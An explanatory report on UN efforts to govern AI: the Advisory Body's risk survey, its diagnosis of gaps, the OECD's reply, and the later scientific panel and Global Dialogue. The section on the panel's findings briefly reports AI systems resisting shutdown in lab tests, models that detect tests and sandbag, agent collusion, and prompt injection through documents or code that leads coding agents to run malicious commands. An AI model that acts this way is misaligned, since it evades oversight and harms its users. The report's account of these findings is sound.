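|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI, such as loss of control | 42% |
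| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The two kinds of unintended harm came last, and were the only ones that worried fewer than half of the experts. This seems to support Kaye and AlgorithmWatch, but the results can't settle the argument over paragraph 29. The office asked about an 18-month period, so someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable in five years could truthfully have answered "not concerned". It also asked whether harm would grow, not how bad it could get, and none of the 14 examples mentioned extinction. The results are still useful on disinformation and discrimination.

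The survey responses cast some doubt on AlgorithmWatch's account of where the fear of losing control comes from. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents from outside the UN's group of Western states averaged 3.28 for unintended autonomous actions, compared with 2.95 for those inside it, one of the largest gaps between the two groups on any question. If the fear came mainly from Western technology money, one would expect the opposite. However, the sample was not random, and the question also covered deceptive or manipulative behaviour.

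The final report still covered worse dangers. In paragraph 207 the members listed developments that might justify creating an international AI agency, including the prospect of uncontrollable systems, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which they said did not yet exist. They suggested that experts watch for these developments in the meantime. Emergency response, a separate function in the interim report, became one possible task of this hypothetical agency. In paragraph 206 the members admitted that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, it may be that "any response will come too late". This is close to the precautionary argument that the signatories had made.

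### What the UN's scientific panel has found since

By July 2026 the UN had a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which was less hesitant. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave the example of inexperienced people using AI for cyberattacks, fraud or the misuse of biotechnology. It also said that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. A press release (United Nations, 2026) announced that a first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

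The panel used "catastrophic" more loosely than the Global Priorities Institute signatories would have, since fraud is not an existential risk, and the panel's executive summary does not mention extinction. But the panel had evidence that the Advisory Body lacked in 2023, from laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Those systems had not escaped anyone's control, and researchers may have designed the tests to provoke the behavior. Still, "cannot be ruled out" is too weak for one part of paragraph 70's scenario, because the tests show that a system resisting people trying to stop it has already occurred.

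The United Nations panel also reported that the risk of losing control grows as developers give more freedom to AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act on their own. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make control even harder. The panel saw new risks when several agents interact, including conflict and collusion. The Pulse Check's experts had been least worried about this area. People can also turn agents against their users. Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents read.

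These findings make the Advisory Body's risk scale for models harder to apply. Rating a model requires testing it, and the panel found that models may detect when they are being tested. Such a model could hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, whether or not a person told it to. Developers design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The final report's plan to watch for uncontrollable systems before deciding whether to create an agency has the same weakness, because it would depend on tests that the most worrying models might be able to evade.

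## What did it find missing in existing AI governance?

In its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body argued that existing efforts to govern AI do not add up to a global system, a problem it called the global governance deficit. The members acknowledged in paragraph 39 that there is no shortage of guides, frameworks and principles. Their complaint includes at least five claims, some better supported than others.

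### What the deficit consists of

The members' main criticism was that much of the world has no say in AI governance. In paragraph 7, they write that many communities, particularly in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), "have been largely missing from these discussions". They gave no figures for this in 2023, but they did in their final report, and this is now the best-documented part of their diagnosis.

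In paragraph 40, the members add that governments use the same words, such as fairness and transparency, but have not agreed how to put them into practice. Some want binding rules and others prefer voluntary ones. The members also complain about a lack of common standards and about competing definitions of AI. In its final report, the Advisory Body counted the AI standards that the main international bodies had adopted, and found 3 in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024. Those bodies still had not agreed on definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency".

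In paragraph 42 the members conclude that AI governance in many jurisdictions "can amount to self-policing" by the people who develop and use AI. This was a fair description of how most governments treated the newest models, although some laws did apply. AlgorithmWatch pointed out that laws on human rights, discrimination, employment and competition already covered AI, and that the EU and Japan had laws on its use by online platforms. China's binding rules for generative AI had been in force since August 2023.

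The interim report also claims, in paragraph 41, that companies are pulling further ahead of regulators in understanding and capacity. Bryson thought it normal and acceptable for regulation to lag, because governments address known harms. This is a good answer when a harm becomes visible early and someone can undo it, but a weaker one when only the developer has the information that would reveal the harm.

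### Three of the nine initiatives

Paragraph 45 describes a gap analysis of nine governance initiatives. They include the Bletchley summit, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the OECD AI Principles, none of which is legally binding.

The 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration included India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda as well as China, so the summit was less dominated by rich countries than the other two initiatives. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies to deal with them. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The later hosts gave more attention to innovation and economic benefits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. Bletchley's most useful result may be the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science by experts from many countries.

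The Hiroshima Process began in May 2023 among the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part. That October, G7 leaders issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct, asking developers of advanced AI to test their systems for risks, publish the systems' limitations and help people recognise AI-generated content. Since 2025, the OECD has published companies' accounts of how they apply the code. This makes their promises easier to compare, though the companies write the accounts themselves.

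The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 together with several non-members. According to the OECD (2024), five of the principles set out values for everyone who works with AI, such as respect for human rights, and five recommend actions to policymakers. The G20 based its own principles on them. OECD governments updated the text in May 2024. The OECD's principles have probably influenced legislation more than the other two initiatives, since the EU's AI Act uses a definition of AI very close to the OECD's. The Advisory Body also adopted the OECD's definition, in its first footnote.

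National rules can disappear faster than any of these. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

The interim report gives no results for individual initiatives. In the final report's chapter on gaps, the Advisory Body's members count countries and documents instead of assessing each of the nine initiatives, so readers cannot tell which ones the members thought were weak, or why.

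### From gaps to functions

Most of the seven functions answer one of the complaints above:

- Function 1, regular assessment of where AI is heading, would help regulators catch up.
- Function 2 would make national rules interoperable, meaning able to work together, and ground them in international norms.
- Function 3 would harmonise standards and frameworks for managing risk.
- Functions 4 and 5 would spread the use of AI and access to talent, data and computing power.
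- Function 6 covers monitoring and emergencies.
- Function 7, compliance and accountability, would replace self-policing.

The complaint about exclusion from decisions appears as "inclusive participation", one of the 15 subfunctions in Table 1, rather than as a function of its own. The members estimated how long each subfunction would take to set up. Six could be ready in 6 to 12 months and five in 12 to 24. Negotiating norms would take 24 to 36 months, and the three hardest tasks would take more than 36.

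The labels and descriptions in Table 1 do not always match. Subfunction 1 is called "scientific assessment", but its description specifies a public review of AI *policies* at least every six months. Scientific assessment and policy review are different jobs for different people, and the confusion between them affected the replies.

### What the OECD said it already did

In March 2024 the OECD answered Table 1 line by line, listing its existing work and often proposing a partnership.

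| Subfunction | Months to set up | Main work the OECD listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific assessment | 6–12 | Database of over 1,000 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions |
| 2. Horizon scanning | 6–12 | Expert group on AI futures |
| 3. Risk classification | 6–12 | Framework for classifying AI systems |
| 4. Access to benefits | 12–24 | Studies of particular sectors |
| 5. Capacity building | 12–24 | Toolkit for the public sector, advice to countries |
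| 6. Joint research and development | 12–24 | Reports on AI in science and business |
| 7. Inclusive participation | 6–12 | Work on involving citizens in policy |
| 8. Convening and learning | 6–12 | Definition of an AI system, network of experts |
| 9. International coordination | 6–12 | GlobalPolicy.ai, a platform shared with the UN, UNESCO and others |
| 10. Policy harmonisation | 12–24 | AI Principles, catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI |
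| 11. Standard setting | 12–24 | Guidance on business conduct, in preparation |
| 12. Norm elaboration | 24–36 | Guidelines for multinational companies |
| 13. Enforcement | Over 36 | Contact points for disputes in 50 countries, AI incidents monitor |
| 14. Stabilisation and response | Over 36 | Exploratory work by the futures group |
| 15. Monitoring and verification | Over 36 | Method for comparing certification schemes with its own guidance |

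The reply is a strong argument against duplicating some existing work. The OECD already updated its policy database every six months, as subfunction 1 required, and offered to extend it to the UN members it did not cover. But the database covered only 70 jurisdictions, while the UN has 193 members, which illustrates the Advisory Body's point about exclusion.

The OECD's claims are less convincing further down the table. Under subfunction 6, countries would do research together, but the OECD mostly listed reports about such research. Its contact points can help settle a complaint against a multinational company, but they are not courts. The OECD also had an interest in showing that it was already doing the work, although it said that access to AI's benefits was a task well suited to the UN.

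Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reached almost the opposite conclusion. It proposed a UN AI Observatory to advance the science of testing, connect national AI safety institutes and track incidents, and said it knew of no existing body with these functions. That claim was more persuasive for testing than for incidents, which the OECD was already recording. Governments later connected their safety institutes outside the UN, through a network launched in November 2024.

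### Too weak, or too ambitious?

AlgorithmWatch called the functions "shockingly under-ambitious". By its count, six of the seven dealt only with observation, voluntary rules or self-regulation. It also objected to the statement that a regional effort for an AI treaty was "already underway", since both the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act were nearly finished. It accepted that a binding global treaty was not feasible for now, but wanted the members to analyse existing binding laws and advise other countries on how to adapt them. This would have been a sensible use of an expert body and fitted an advisory mandate better than designing an enforcement system.

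Two industry groups thought the functions went too far. In joint comments, WITSA, a worldwide alliance of technology associations, and the US trade group CTA wrote that regulating AI was "well beyond the UN's international role". They warned against any new supervisory body that overlapped with national ones, and against forcing companies to publish their models or trade secrets. They supported dialogue and voluntary programmes to widen access. Their point about overlap resembles the OECD's, but it doesn't apply to countries that have no AI regulator.

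Opinion inside the Advisory Body may have been closer to AlgorithmWatch's than the text suggests. TIME reported that Artigas, its co-chair, warned that such recommendations must eventually become binding or risk insignificance. The final report moved away from that position, noting in paragraph 50 feedback that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations.

Kaye asked why interoperability was the solution if the problem was that a few companies and states held too much power. A country might have good reasons for unusual rules on data, and harmonising them could mainly benefit multinational companies. One possible answer is that companies may not offer their products in a small country with unusual rules. Bryson expected this to push small countries to group their rules together, without any global regime. She also warned against large companies' efforts to create a single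 worldwide jurisdiction that suits them. The members never explained how much difference between countries they would accept, which they would need to do to answer Kaye's question.

Kaye's complaint about the missing UN human rights office had more effect. He wanted the office to have a central role, and asked the members to use the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out companies' responsibilities to the people they affect. The final report mentions both and describes human rights as central to AI governance, but it does not give the office the role he wanted.

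Bryson's main example of neglected work was the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. She thought it had already done the job of Function 2. It did part of that job by giving governments a common set of norms, but it is not binding and cannot make one country's product tests valid in another, which is the harder part of interoperability. The interim report should still have built on the Recommendation. In the part on the deficit, the members only list UNESCO among several bodies working on AI.

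### Three gaps and a famous number

In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body regrouped the deficit in AI governance into three gaps: representation, coordination and implementation. To assess the representation gap, it checked which of the UN's 193 members had joined each of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the group drafting the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none.

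The figure of seven is not very informative, because the seven countries that were party to every initiative are the G7 members. No other country was party to the G7 ministers' statement, so the total could not have been higher, however open the other initiatives were. Two other countries were party to six of the seven initiatives, and the one they lacked must have been the G7 statement. If that statement had been left out, nine countries would have been party to all the remaining initiatives.

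The 118 does not depend on that choice. Every G7 country was in the other six initiatives too, so removing the statement leaves the number unchanged. The excluded countries are also concentrated in the regions one would expect:

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
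| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

Another 21 countries were in only one initiative, so dropping a different initiative from the sample could have raised the total to at most 139.

Leaving out the UN's own work affects the count far more. All 118 countries belonged to UNESCO when it adopted its Recommendation, so including it would have reduced the number to zero. The members disclosed in a footnote that they had left out the Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The omission is defensible if the question is whether groups outside the UN represent the world. But someone who sees only the headline figure could easily conclude that 118 countries had never agreed to any international text on AI, which is false. The count does show that most countries had no seat in the groups where the leading AI powers were working out their positions.

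The gap in coordination exists within the UN as well. UNSCEB (2024), the board that brings together the heads of UN organisations, surveyed the UN system's work on AI. Drawing on that survey, the Advisory Body counted 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 documents written specifically about AI, none of them binding. The binding instruments, which include human rights treaties and weapons conventions, support AlgorithmWatch's argument that AI does not exist in a legal vacuum, but someone has to work out what they mean for AI.

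The gap in implementation is largely a shortage of money. The members estimated that building AI capacity in poorer countries would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, and found no global fund with the size and mandate to provide it. The digital stream of one existing UN fund had financed only one project, for $250,000.

### What governments created

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, on 22 September 2024. They committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The UN AI Advisory Body says the Compact was adopted by consensus, but Russia and a few allies had objected to the wider pact that contained it. They wanted to add a clause against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the proposal. Argentina later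 dissociated itself from the pact.

The final report probably did not influence the Compact, although according to the OECD's policy database the Compact took up several of its recommendations. The report came out three days before the vote, and drafts of the Compact had included a panel and a dialogue since the spring. The interim report or the technology envoy's office is a more plausible influence.

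Agreeing on the details took another eleven months. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced an early draft in its comments, which would have had the panel identify "model biases" and gaps in countries' capacity. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) quoted another part of the draft, which placed an advisory committee alongside the experts. The General Assembly adopted a simpler resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. It created a single panel, whose members serve for three years in their personal capacity and summarise existing research once a year. Their reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

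The United States opposed the panel when the General Assembly voted on its members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay also against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and the US had told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. The objection is exaggerated as a description of the panel's mandate, since the panel has no power to control anything. It makes more sense as a worry about what the UN might later build on the panel's findings. The vote came 26 months after the interim report, in which the Advisory Body's members thought scientific assessment could be in place within a year.

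The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026. CCIA (2026) had hoped for a forum where companies would take part "on equal footing with governments", while AlgorithmWatch wanted nearly the opposite. Under the resolution, the Dialogue's co-chairs produce a summary, and it makes no binding decisions. The Advisory Body had recommended two meetings a year, where governments could also voluntarily report serious AI incidents. Governments agreed to one a year, and the next is due in New York in 2027.
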